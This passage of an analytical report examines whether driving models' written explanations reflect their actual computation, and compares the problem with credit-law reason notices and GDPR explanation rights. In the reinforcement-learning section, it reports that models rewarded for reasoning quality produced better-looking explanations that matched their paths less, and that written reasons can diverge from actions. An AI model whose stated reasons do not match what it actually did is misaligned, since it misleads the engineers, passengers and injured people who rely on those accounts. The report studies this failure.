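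In one of the failures, rising demand for power suddenly reversed about 15 hours into the run. The controller let the power imbalance between the two halves of the core exceed its 5% limit. The blocks let an investigator start by re-running that moment with the external block held at its value from before the reversal. If the boron command hardly changes, the controller had not responded to the new demand. If it changes a lot, the fault lies in how the final network combined the new demand with the state of the core.

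This works because the reactor's measurements are already separate. A camera image mixes the lorry, the cyclist and the wet road in the same pixels, so engineers can't give each its own encoder just by routing the inputs. A network has to extract them first, and it can leak other information into the concepts. For a camera-based car, physical quantities may still make better concepts than descriptions such as "close to another vehicle". An engineer can compare a predicted gap of 21.5 metres with the lidar reading for the same instant, and the comparison would reveal a half-metre error that appears only on wet roads.

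## Explanations in words from driving and robot models

Engineers choose the list of concepts before the drive, so a planner with a dozen concepts can't show that it slowed for a toll gate or a fallen tree if neither is on the list. A language model can describe anything it has words for, and several companies now build controllers that output a sentence such as "slowing for the pedestrian on the crossing" along with the path. How much such a sentence proves about why the car slowed depends on where the words enter the computation.

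### Where the words enter the computation

The simplest design adds a separate commentator. The controller computes an action a = π(o) from the sensor data o, and a second model then writes the words c from o and a. The commentator works with any controller, but its words can't have caused the action, because it writes them afterwards. Yin and colleagues built a system in which a language model turns the surrogate's fuzzy rules and importance scores into a report and answers follow-up questions. An engineer can check the report against the rules, but the report can be no more accurate than the rules, and the language model may add errors.

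A side-by-side model computes a shared internal representation z = g(o) and has two outputs, the action a = f(z) and the words c = h(z). *DSDrive* (2025) and *VECTOR-Drive* (2026) describe driving networks with one output for written reasoning and another for the path. The words come from the same network as the action, but h, like a probe, may use parts of z that f ignores. If the path output never receives the words, changing them can't change the path, so an engineer can only test them by changing the scene or the representation.

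A reasoning-first model writes c from o and then computes a from both:

c ~ p(c | o), a ~ p(a | c, o)

Here the words could be a cause of the action, but the path can also depend directly on the scene, because o appears in the second formula too. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes this in NVIDIA's Alpamayo. The part that computes the path receives the network's stored results for the images, the car's recent motion and the prompt, as well as for the written reasoning, so it could brake for a pedestrian in the image regardless of the written reasoning. *NaviDriveVLM* (2026) uses a large network with fixed weights to write the reasoning and a small trained network to drive from it.

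*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola et al., 2026) sets out what full faithfulness would require. The action *a* would have to depend on the scene only through the words *c*, a ~ p(a | c), so that overwriting "keep lane" with "turn right" always produced a right turn. The words would then work like a concept bottleneck. But a planner that received only "slow for the lorry" would drive badly, because the sentence doesn't give the exact distance to the lorry. Developers therefore have good reason to let the planner use the scene as well, even though this weakens the explanation.

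### How Waymo and NVIDIA train reasoning-first models

*EMMA* (Hwang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a Waymo research model built on Google's Gemini. The model writes a description of the scene, a list of the important objects with their coordinates, what each object is doing and one of 12 driving decisions. Then it writes the planned path, also as text. Software produced all the explanations in the training data. Perception and prediction models picked the objects, Gemini described them, and a fixed procedure worked out the decision from the path the car had driven.

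Hwang and colleagues report that adding the reasoning improves planning. They also found no significant difference in quality between writing the reasoning first and writing the path first. A path written first can't depend on reasoning written afterward, so most of the benefit probably comes from learning to write explanations during training.

NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) uses more carefully prepared training explanations. In some earlier data sets, labellers watched the whole video and gave reasons that appeared only after the decision. NVIDIA's labellers first list the relevant objects using only the two seconds before the decision. They then watch the next six seconds, choose the driver's decision from a fixed list, and write a sentence linking it to those objects. GPT-5 follows a similar procedure for most of the 700,000 video segments, and NVIDIA wants people to label or check about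 a tenth. These explanations are better than ones based on later events, but they are still an onlooker's account of why a human driver slowed down or changed lane.

The model first learns to output paths, then to imitate explanations and paths together. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs and training favours those with higher scores. NVIDIA measured the effect of the explanations on a small version with half a billion weights. For each difficult recorded scene, the model predicted six paths, and the team measured how far the best one was from the real path over six seconds. This distance averaged 0.994 metres after training on paths alone and 0.868 metres with explanations, an improvement of about 12%. Adding only the names of basic movements, such as "gentle decelerate", reduced the distance to 0.928 metres, about half of that improvement.

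In 75 simulated scenarios, the share of runs in which the car left the road fell from 17% to 11%. Close encounters fell from 4% to 3%, but the margins of error were two to three percentage points, so this difference could be due to chance. Writing a sentence of about 40 word pieces took 70 of the 99 milliseconds the model needed for each decision.

The reinforcement learning results matter more for explanation. NVIDIA rewarded the model for the quality of its reasoning (as graded by another AI model), consistency between its words and its planned path, and safety.

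| Training | Reasoning grade (0–5) | Match between words and path | Average path error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m |
| With a reward for reasoning | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m |
| With a reward for matching as well | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m |
| With a reward for safety as well | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 m |

Rewarding good reasoning alone made the explanations look much better but match the path less often. The second reward corrected this, but it only checks whether the manoeuvre in the sentence agrees with the path. Training could satisfy it by fitting the words to a path the network would have produced anyway.

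Better driving isn't evidence that the explanations are true, either. Foutter and colleagues compared Alpamayo on 200 samples before and after reinforcement learning, and an annotator judged whether the reasoning fitted the scene. The path often improved where the reasoning did not, and sometimes where the reasoning got worse.

### Editing the words

Song and colleagues compared separately trained networks. A more direct test is to change the words inside one trained model, and Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) did this with four models in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They changed the decision in each model's own reasoning, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right", and then recomputed the path with the same images and random seed.

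Any change of wording might affect a network slightly, so they also tested a paraphrase and subtracted its effect. For scale, they measured how far the path moved when they blanked out the cameras. The table gives the average shift in metres. ORION's results come from 799 scenes and the others from 349 recorded driving events.

| Model | Text deleted | Decision rewritten | Decision negated | Decision taken from another scene | Cameras blanked |
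| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ORION | 0.18 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 3.28 |

ORION and AutoVLA reacted more to losing the text than to receiving the wrong decision, so the presence of text affected them more than its meaning. Alpamayo-1.5 reacted to the meaning in all three tests, and these reactions were 14% to 19% as large as its reaction to losing its cameras. According to Manalu and colleagues, it differs from the version of Alpamayo-R1 they tested only in that it was trained with reinforcement learning, so this training may have strengthened the link between words and path.

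The link between the words and the path is still weak. The largest shift for Alpamayo-1.5 was 0.64 metres on average and 2.1 metres at the end of the path. A car that holds 10 m/s for six seconds travels 60 metres, while one that brakes at 2.5 m/s² stops after 20 metres. If the words determined the path, changing "stop" to "keep going" should move the endpoint by tens of metres. Some of the edits concerned only small sideways movements, which lowers the average, but 2.1 metres is too little for a model that generally did what its sentence described.

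Deleting the explanation changed Alpamayo-1.5's path hardly more than paraphrasing it did, but replacing it with a wrong one made the model drive differently. The explanation can therefore influence the path, but it usually adds little to what the planner already gets from the scene.

Manalu and colleagues also checked whether the unedited words described the path correctly. When AutoVLA's reasoning included a move to the left or right, the path ended on that side in 187 of 202 cases on one data set and 66 of 74 on the other. For Alpamayo-1.5, it did so in 71 of 155 cases, no better than chance. AutoVLA's words therefore described its path well, although reversing them had little effect. The likely reason is that the words and the path both follow from something else, such as the navigation instruction.

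This check may be unfair to Alpamayo. Many of its sentences describe a slight move around an obstacle, after which the car returns to the middle of its lane. On a road that bends left, a car that correctly moves right around a lorry still ends up to the left of where it started. A fairer check would measure the car's position in its lane as it passes the obstacle.

### Changing the scene

An engineer can also change the scene and have the model write new reasoning. In 425 cases across three models, Manalu and colleagues edited the camera images to erase the object that the model had named, along with its shadow and reflections. The missing object never appeared in the new reasoning. This is good evidence that the reasoning depends on what the cameras show.

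The path did not always change to match the new words. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5 had planned to nudge right around a stopped truck. After the edit, its reasoning changed to nudging left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but the path stayed about the same. Manalu and colleagues do not report the number of such cases.

Foutter and colleagues did the opposite and added hazards, such as a fire on the road or a falling cyclist, to images of 66 scenes. Gemini drew the hazards and also judged the responses. Their own model did best. Its path was a proper response to the hazard in 21 scenes, and its reasoning was in 12. The reasoning both identified the hazard and correctly explained the path in only five scenes. In the other 16 scenes with a suitable path, a passenger would not have had an adequate explanation for the manoeuvre. Alpamayo-1.5 passed the combined test in about three scenes,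 so when Foutter and colleagues describe their model as 1.6 times better, the difference is about two scenes.

Foutter and colleagues trained their model with a critic, a second network that checks five links in each output: scene to description, description to justification, justification to decision, justification to path, and decision to path. On about 20,000 German driving scenarios, all five links held in 61% of outputs, compared with 43% after training for path accuracy alone. The average path error was slightly higher with the critic, at 4.32 metres compared with 4.17. Gemini both judged these results and labelled the critic's training data, so the model may partly have learned what Gemini accepts. Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that a model could pass all five checks and still compute its path without using the words it wrote.

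### Reasons that the planner never had

An investigator can also test an explanation without re-running the planner, by listing what the planner received and checking whether the explanation cites anything else. In NVIDIA's experiments, Alpamayo-R1 used two forward-facing cameras and two seconds of history. If its explanation cited a car closing from behind, or a child who ran across ten seconds earlier, that reason would almost certainly be invented. Motional's experimental planner never received cyclists as input, so the same check would expose an explanation that mentioned one. The test can only rule reasons out, because a model can also cite an input that made no difference.

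*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) is a test built around this distinction. An object counts as an active cause if removing it from the last two seconds would have changed the car's speed, acceleration or direction. Suppose a car drives through a junction on a green light while a pedestrian waits at the kerb and a van is parked on the right. The light is an active cause. The pedestrian is not, but would become one by stepping into the road. The van is irrelevant. A model that mentions all three to explain its action has described the scene correctly but has not identified the cause.

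They asked 13 models, ten of them built for driving, 7,285 questions of this kind. The best model answered 70.6% correctly, and four did worse than guessing. They also asked for new paths under a changed condition, such as a red light instead of a green one. Most models either overreacted or kept their original path, and those that answered the questions better did not predict better paths. With so few models, a moderate relationship between the two abilities would be easy to miss. But a model's good answers about causes are not enough to show that its path takes those causes into account.

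### The case for and against explanations in words

The best argument for written explanations is that they can cover things no engineer had to foresee. NVIDIA's labellers choose the decision from a fixed list but can give any reason for it, and its models have produced sentences about construction barricades, speed bumps and toll signals. The explanations also stop mentioning objects that are no longer in the scene, and learning to write them seems to improve driving in difficult situations. Because the explanations are often right, an engineer with thousands of hours of recordings can use them as a convenient way to search for every stop that might have involved a toll gate.

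The main argument against explanations in words is that people may trust a fluent sentence whether or not it is true. Atakishiyev and colleagues note that researchers have pursued explanations for end-to-end driving mainly to increase public trust and transparency. None of the experiments above measured trust, so they don't show how large this effect is. But NVIDIA's training results show that a developer can greatly improve how an explanation reads while making it a worse description of what the car does, and a passenger would see only the improvement. A sentence with "because" in it also looks like a full answer, unlike a list of concept values, which looks technical and incomplete.

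An engineer can repeat the editing test on a single recorded event. They replace the model's sentence with a paraphrase, then with the opposite decision, and compare the braking. Alpamayo builds each path from random noise, so they should run each version with the recorded seed and several others. If the opposite sentence leaves the braking unchanged, the report shouldn't give the original sentence as the reason. If the braking changes, the words had some influence, but the engineer still has to erase the pedestrian from the images to find out whether the car braked for her.

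## Statements of reasons in credit law and whether they fit a controller

Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) has required lenders in the United States to give reasons for refusing credit. The act covers only credit, so it doesn't apply when a car brakes or swerves. But the rules address a problem that also arises in explaining controllers. A calculation combines many factors, and somebody has to choose a few of them to give as the reasons.

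### What a lender owes a refused applicant

Regulation B and its official commentary set out the details of the duty. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, now maintains both. A creditor has the duty when it takes "adverse action", which usually means refusing an application but can also mean closing one borrower's account or worsening its terms.

Under the CFPB's commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, a creditor has 30 days to notify an applicant once it has all the information it normally considers. The creditor can either include the reasons in that notice or tell applicants that they have a right to them, as the Federal Reserve Board (2011) explained when it was still in charge of the rules. If it does the latter, an applicant has 60 days to ask for the reasons, and the creditor has 30 days to answer.

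The creditor must give its principal reasons and make them specific. Under Regulation B, as quoted in America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, it is not enough to say that the creditor followed its internal standards or policies, or that the applicant's score was too low. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help. The reasons must accurately describe the factors the creditor actually considered or scored, and the creditor can't leave out a factor that was a principal reason.

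The creditor doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant. It can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the residence was too short. It must give the true reason even when the connection with repaying a loan is unclear, as in the commentary's example of "age of automobile". It cannot instead give a plausible reason that played no part in the decision.

When a lender combines a scoring system with a human review, the reasons it gives for a refusal must come from the stage that the applicant failed. If she passed the scoring stage and a loan officer refused her, the notice must state the factors the officer relied on, even if the scoring system also used them. If her score fell in a grey area and the officer then refused her, the reasons must come from both stages.

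### Choosing the reasons by comparison

For scoring systems, the commentary describes two acceptable ways to select the reasons. Both measure how far the applicant's points for each factor fall below the average, either among applicants who scored at or slightly above the pass mark or among all applicants.

Here is an invented case in which the pass mark is 100 and the applicant scored 70.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
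| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income | 20 | 26 | 6 | 35 | 15 |
| Payment history | 25 | 38 | 13 | 32 | 7 |
| Length of credit history | 10 | 14 | 4 | 20 | 10 |
| Existing debt | 15 | 23 | 8 | 28 | 13 |
| Total | 70 | 101 | 31 | 115 | 45 |

Suppose the lender gives two reasons. If it compares the applicant with people who narrowly passed, the reasons are payment history and existing debt. If it compares the applicant with all applicants, they are income and existing debt, and payment history drops from first place to last. Both notices would be accurate and lawful. They differ because the comparison differs, as the braking attributions did for slow traffic and an open road. The commentary does not require the lender to tell the applicant which comparison it used.

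The commentary also accepts any other method whose results are substantially similar to those of either comparison. When the two comparisons disagree, as they do here, this gives a creditor considerable freedom in choosing a method.

These methods suit a scorecard, where each factor has its own points. In a neural network, the effect of income may depend on debt, so the lender must choose an attribution method, such as Shapley values, to assign points to income alone. The lender also has to decide how to group the inputs. Suppose a model has 40 variables about past payments, each of which lowers an applicant's score by 0.3 points, and one variable for time at her address, which lowers it by 5. If the lender ranks the variables separately, time at address comes first. If it groups the 40 as "payment history", they lower the score by 12 points together and come first. Engineers explaining a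 controller's action would face the same choice between ranking pixels and ranking whole objects.

### The separate notice about credit reports

The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) requires a second notice when a lender relies on a report from a credit bureau. The lender must name the bureau and tell the applicant that she can get a free copy of the report and dispute mistakes in it. According to the commentary, a lender that used a credit score must also disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one of them is the number of recent inquiries about her.

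These key factors don't satisfy ECOA, because they explain the score and not the refusal. An applicant might have a mediocre score because of old debts, while the lender refused her because she had just changed jobs. Similarly, explaining why a controller's perception system labelled something a bicycle doesn't explain why its planner steered round it.

The FCRA also covers insurance. In *Safeco Insurance Co. of America v. Burr* (2007), the Supreme Court decided when an insurer's first quote to a new customer counts as an increase caused by a credit report. The customers wanted the quote compared with the price for someone with the best possible credit. The Court chose as its baseline the price the same customer would have got if the insurer had ignored his credit score. It also read "based on" as a but-for test, so an insurer owes no notice if the price would have been the same without the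 report. One practical argument was that under the customers' baseline, almost everybody would get notices and people would stop reading them.

### What still applies in 2026

The CFPB used to publish guidance on how the duty applies to complex models. In Circular 2022-03, it took the position that a creditor can't excuse a missing or vague reason by pointing to the complexity of its algorithm. In Circular 2023-03, the CFPB (2023) concluded that lenders that use such models can't rely on the checklist of reasons in its sample forms when those reasons are not accurate or specific.

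The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. They were among nearly 70 guidance documents the CFPB revoked that month, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining*, which showed no replacement for either circular in April 2026. In its withdrawal notice in the Federal Register (2025), the CFPB gave general reasons for withdrawing all the documents: it now wants guidance only where it is necessary and reduces the burden on companies, it is cutting back enforcement, and nobody should have relied on non-binding documents. It added that the withdrawal is not necessarily final.

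Withdrawing a circular doesn't change the law it interpreted. The commentary requires that reasons accurately describe the factors actually used, and it has no exception for complex models. Refused applicants can still sue, and other agencies also enforce the law. But a lender that gives careless reasons now has less to fear from the CFPB.

The CFPB then amended Regulation B through a final rule of 22 April, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026). The rule states that ECOA doesn't prohibit neutral policies merely because they affect one group worse than another. It also narrows the ban on discouraging applicants and restricts lending programmes for disadvantaged groups. It took effect on 21 July, according to GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026). None of these changes concerns the notice duty, and the CFPB's summary page for the regulation, *12 CFR Part 1002*,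 still lists notices of adverse action among the topics covered, so the duty appears to be unchanged. In a separate rule of 1 May, the CFPB stopped requiring lenders to send it their reasons for refusing small businesses, but that rule doesn't concern what lenders tell applicants.

Even before the withdrawals, some car-loan companies had not checked that their methods for selecting reasons gave accurate results, according to the CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (2025). Their models sometimes used more than a thousand input variables. Examiners told the companies to test the methods, and the companies responded with new policies and reports on their validation work. The CFPB doesn't say how many of the reasons were wrong.

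These lenders had a legal duty to give accurate explanations, in most cases 30 days to do so, and inputs with names. If they had still not tested their explanations, a carmaker with no such duty seems unlikely to test a controller's explanations unprompted.

### The choices behind "principal reasons"

*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2020) is the best-known criticism of such notices. It argues that any explanation that picks out a few factors depends on choices the recipient can't see, and helps her only if several assumptions hold.

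One assumption is that a change in a factor corresponds to something the applicant can do. An applicant told that her income is too low might take a better-paid job and then score lower because she has just changed jobs. Another is that we can compare changes in different factors by looking at the data. The spread of incomes and of years at an address among past applicants doesn't show which of the two this applicant would find easier to change. A third is that the factors matter only to this loan, although a change that pleases a lender may be bad for her in other ways. A fourth is that the model stays the same until she reapplies, responds to each factor in one direction only, and gives a yes-or-no answer.

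The lender has to make these choices. It could highlight factors that suit its own interests or reveal the least about its model. To choose factors that help the applicant, it would need to know much more about her life, and she may not want to share that information. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan don't think a better formula can remove this conflict.

Computer scientists have answered parts of the criticism. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2019) shows that a lender with a linear model can check whether each refused applicant has any feasible set of changes that would lead to approval. *Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2021) accounts for factors that affect one another. In its example, a lender approves anyone whose salary plus five times her savings reaches $225,000. An applicant has a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000. If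 only one factor changes, she needs a salary of $100,000 or savings of $30,000. But if her savings grow by 30 cents for every extra dollar of salary, a salary of $85,000 is enough, because her savings will reach $28,000. The calculation needs a correct model of how salary affects savings, though, and a lender rarely has one.

Another reply is that the duty to give reasons had purposes besides advice. The Senate committee that proposed it in 1976 also wanted to discourage discrimination and let applicants correct mistakes. An applicant whose notice cites late payments she never made can use it to dispute the error immediately, whether or not the lender picked the best baseline.

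I think this reply defends the notices convincingly, but it doesn't answer the criticism of how the reasons are selected. A lender that is allowed to choose between two baselines and group its variables as it likes can often keep an embarrassing factor out of the top four.

For a controller, it hardly matters whether a person could easily change a factor, because a pedestrian won't reapply as a loan applicant might. But the assumption that the decision is yes or no, and shifts in only one direction as a factor changes, fails badly. As the gap to an obstacle shrinks, a car may first do nothing, then brake, and then swerve because braking is no longer enough. A short gap could therefore be a reason for braking at 20 metres and for not braking at 8.

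### Comparing the two element by element

| Element | Credit | Vehicle with a neural controller |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Person entitled to reasons | Someone who applied for credit or already has it | Often a stranger, such as a pedestrian |
| Decision-maker | The creditor | Developer, fleet operator, safety driver, suppliers |
| Adverse action | A refusal or worse terms | One of thousands of commands, or a failure to act |
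| Timing | Notice within 30 days | An action that lasts a fraction of a second |
| Specificity | Named factors, usually four at most | Sensor data and internal numbers, mostly without names |
| Purpose | Deter discrimination, correct mistakes, help the applicant | Prevent a repeat, establish who answers for the harm |

Credit law's duty to give reasons is hard to apply to a controller because there is no applicant. In credit, the application identifies who should get the notice and lets the outcome be compared with what the applicant asked for. A pedestrian has asked the car for nothing, and a robotaxi passenger has asked for a journey but not for a particular rate of braking. A duty for controllers would have to be triggered by harm instead of a request, and it would have to extend to the family of someone who died.

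A notice requirement for controllers would also need a threshold. A car that acts ten times a second constantly makes somebody slightly worse off, such as the driver behind who has to slow down. If each of these actions required a notice, the Supreme Court's worry about notices that nobody reads would apply far more strongly. A collision or an injury is a more workable trigger, but it doesn't identify which action to explain. In the Tempe crash, the software's most important "action" in the last two seconds was to hold back its braking, but the decisive errors came earlier.

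The commentary offers a useful model for cases with several decision-makers. When an applicant applies to several creditors through one intermediary, a single notice can cover them all if it shows which reasons belong to which creditor. A notice about the Tempe crash could similarly have separated Uber's path prediction, the operator's inattention and the decision to switch off Volvo's braking system. The comparison isn't exact, because creditors decide independently while a planner works from the perception system's output, so the reason for one component's action may be an error made by another.

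Timing is a smaller obstacle than it may seem, because a lender's computer may also decide in milliseconds and the law gives the lender 30 days to send the notice. The evidence has to last until the notice is written, however. Regulation B makes lenders keep the records of a consumer's application for 25 months, but a car may overwrite its sensor data within minutes unless something triggers the recorder.

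### What a credit-style notice would leave out

A notice about the Tempe crash in the style of Regulation B might list "object classification, predicted path of object, distance to object" as its principal reasons. The software used all three, and they are as specific as "length of residence", yet the woman's family would learn almost nothing from them. Credit applicants can usually guess which way a factor counted, since they know, for example, that lenders prefer long residence to short, but few people could guess that the software discarded the woman's earlier positions whenever it changed her label.

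The notice would also leave out Uber's own choices, because a list of inputs can contain only facts about the scene and the car. In credit, the reasons come from the applicant's record and don't include the lender's pass mark. Regulation B treats a reference to internal policies as insufficient because lenders could use it to avoid giving a real answer. At Tempe, however, the one-second suppression and the cap on braking were internal policies, and they explain more about the last two seconds than any fact about the woman does. Under a heading such as "principal reasons", an entry like "pedestrian not at crosswalk" would seem to blame her.

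The strongest argument against copying the credit rule seems to be that it was designed to tell people what in their own file counted against them, while someone hit by a self-driving car mostly needs to know what the company did. A rule for controllers should therefore require companies to disclose not only the inputs but also the settings and design decisions that affected the outcome, which lenders usually leave out.

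Notices also serve different purposes in the two fields. A refused applicant can respond by paying off a debt, but a cyclist shouldn't have to buy a brighter jacket so that a classifier will detect her. Notices can help correct mistakes in both fields, but with a controller the company has to make the correction, and other road users get most of the benefit. Notices are a weak check on discrimination in both fields. If a perception system missed children more often than adults, no family could tell from its own notice, just as one refused applicant can't see how a lender treats everyone else.

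### What does carry over

Several parts of the credit rule still make sense for a controller:

- The reasons have to be the ones that the system actually used. A sentence that a commentator model wrote after the braking would not qualify unless someone had checked it against the controller.
- An odd reason is still a reason. If a car braked for a shadow, the explanation has to give the shadow, even though "possible obstacle" sounds better.
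- The reasons must come from the component that decided. When a backup system stops the car, the planner's scores are the wrong place to look.
- A score is not a reason. "The planner rated this path highest" is no better than "you did not reach the required score".
- Whoever selects the reasons should test the method of selection, as the examiners told the car-loan companies to do.

The principle that complexity is no excuse also applies to controllers, but following it can do more harm. A lender that can't explain its model can go back to a simpler one, though it will then make some bad loans and refuse some good applicants. If a carmaker does the same and the simpler controller drives worse, people may be hurt. A strict rule of "no reasons, no deployment" could therefore be a mistake where no readable controller performs as well. A weaker rule is easier to defend: complexity doesn't excuse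 a company from keeping the records, investigating, and admitting which part of the action it can't explain.

### Where consumer law already reaches vehicles

Some lenders can stop a borrower's car from starting. In *Miss a Payment? Good Luck Moving That Car* (2014), Corkery and Silver-Greenberg of the New York Times reported that about two million vehicles in the United States had devices for this purpose, mostly under loans to people with poor credit. Disabling a car is a physical action by a creditor against its own customer, so ECOA might seem to apply directly.

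Credit law usually doesn't entitle a borrower to a statement of reasons when a creditor disables her car. Regulation B's definition of adverse action excludes steps that a creditor takes because a borrower is behind with payments. According to the text in BankersOnline's *Part 1002*, an action that fits both the definition and an exclusion does not count as adverse action. The borrower therefore has no right to a statement of reasons under ECOA, at least if she really is behind. When the CFPB sued the loan servicer USASF Servicing in 2023 for disabling the cars of borrowers who were not in default, it relied on the ban on unfair practices. The devices that disable cars follow simple rules about payments, but the exclusion would apply equally if a neural network chose which cars to disable.

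Insurance is more closely connected to controllers, because the evidence can include the controller's own actions. *Automakers Are Sharing Consumers' Driving Behavior With Insurance Companies* (Hill, 2024), also in the New York Times, describes a man who leased a Chevrolet Bolt and whose premium rose by 21%. An insurance agent told him that a report from the data company LexisNexis was a factor. The report listed 640 trips over six months, with any speeding, hard braking and sharp acceleration. The carmaker, General Motors, later settled with the Federal Trade Commission, which barred it from giving such data to consumer reporting agencies for five years.

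If an insurer raises a premium because of a report like this, it must send the driver an FCRA notice. She can use the notice to get the data, but it doesn't have to explain which trips raised her premium. An insurer that collects the data through its own app may not have to send a notice, since no reporting agency is involved.

If the car's automatic emergency braking stopped hard for a vehicle that wasn't there, a report that lists only "hard braking" would count this against the driver. She could dispute the entry, and the agency would generally have 30 days to investigate and would have to delete anything it couldn't verify. To settle the dispute properly, someone would have to compare the software's braking command with the position of her brake pedal, but a list of trips contains neither.

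## Rights to explanation and disclosure after an accident

European data protection law gives rights to people who never applied for anything. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers anyone whose personal data an organisation processes, which could include a pedestrian who appears in a car's camera footage. (The GDPR calls the responsible organisation the "controller", a use of the word that has nothing to do with steering or braking.)

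Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation can make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people subject to these decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers long disagreed about whether this amounts to a right to an explanation, according to the Dutch research programme AlgoSoc's commentary *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024). In February 2025, the EU's highest court decided that it does.

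### The refused phone contract

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union in 2025, began when a mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy enough. Dun & Bradstreet later gave her information that showed a very good credit standing, and told her only that certain social and demographic data had received "equal weighting".

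An Austrian court found this explanation insufficient in 2019. The City of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling, so the woman went to a second court, which appointed an expert. The expert thought Dun & Bradstreet had to disclose the data it had used, the mathematical formula and her value for each factor. It would also have to supply a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer.

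The Court of Justice held that the woman has a right to an explanation, which she can understand, of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The complexity of the calculation doesn't excuse a company from explaining it. If the assessment that led to the refusal differed from the result reported to her, Dun & Bradstreet must also explain the difference.

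A complete list of a neural network's weights and intermediate values would fail this test. A readable explanation that doesn't match the computation would also fail, because of the word "actually". The judgment therefore requires an explanation that is both short and faithful to the computation. The duty also requires more than a US credit notice, which can name a factor without explaining how it affected the decision.

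Dun & Bradstreet had argued that a trade secret excused it from telling her more. Under the judgment, a company that makes this claim must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The Court also ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access when it would compromise a trade secret.

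This procedure would work well after an accident. An expert working for the court could compare a company's explanation with the logs and the weights, even if neither became public. But the judgment doesn't require anyone to make this comparison, so the injured person would depend on the authority's skill and budget.

### Answering with a counterfactual

The Court suggested that, for a credit profile, it might be enough to tell the person to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell had proposed explanations of this kind in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017). A refused applicant might learn, for example, that she would have got the loan with an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000. They argued that such a statement can help her understand the decision, contest it or get a better result next time,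 and that the company can give it without revealing how its model works.

To find the nearest alternative x′ to the actual inputs x, their method minimises

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where f is the model, y′ is the output that the person wanted, and λ increases until f(x′) is close enough to y′. MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of input k, a measure of how much that input typically varies in the data. Dividing by it makes changes in different inputs comparable.

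With this scaling, the company's choice of recordings can change the explanation of the same action. The one-unit braking controller, for example, stops braking if the gap rises by 0.5 or the closing speed falls by 0.667. If the gap typically varies by 0.25 and the speed by 0.1, these changes count as 2 and 6.7, so the explanation is the change in the gap, which is smaller. If the gap typically varies by 0.1 and the speed by 0.25, they count as 5 and 2.7, so the explanation is the change in speed. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell accept that a varied set of counterfactuals can be more useful than the nearest one alone.

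Counterfactuals are a practical kind of answer for a controller because an engineer can test them with a re-run. After an accident, however, the Court's version could be less useful, because it concerns changes in the person's own data. A company could tell a pedestrian that its car would have braked if she had used the crossing. For the Tempe crash, a counterfactual about the software would be more useful, such as whether the car would have braked if it had kept the woman's earlier positions each time it reclassified her. A pedestrian could better obtain that kind of answer through the Court's main requirement, an explanation of the procedure.

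### Is braking a decision about a person?

The right to this explanation depends on whether Article 22 covers an action such as braking or failing to brake. One can reasonably argue that it does, because a driverless car acts without human involvement and a collision affects someone far more than a refused phone contract. The GDPR's definition of profiling includes predicting a person's "location or movements", and a planner does this when it predicts where a pedestrian will walk. The Court has also interpreted "decision" broadly. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, as AlgoSoc explains, an automated step could count as the decision if it played a determining role in the outcome.

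However, Article 22 applies only if the system processes personal data. Footage in which someone could recognise the pedestrian probably qualifies, but an entry in the planner's list such as "pedestrian, 21 metres, moving left" may not if nobody can link it to her. The GDPR's examples of automated decisions are refusals of online credit applications and recruitment without human involvement. Both involve evaluating the applicant, whereas a car should brake for anyone in its path.

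The consequences of a broad reading are an even stronger objection. If braking for a pedestrian were a decision under Article 22, the company would need one of the three exceptions. The pedestrian has no contract with the company and has not consented, so the car could lawfully drive near her only if a specific law authorised it and provided suitable safeguards. The rights to ask for human intervention and to contest the decision would also make little sense half a second before impact. A court would probably avoid these results by adopting the narrower reading, but the question remains open because neither *SCHUFA* nor *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* concerned a machine that acts on the physical world.

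Article 22 fits better when a car evaluates an identified person. Suppose a network monitors the driver through a camera inside the car, concludes that she is unfit to drive, and stops the car. It has assessed her behaviour or health from data about her, so she could plausibly demand an explanation of how it did so.

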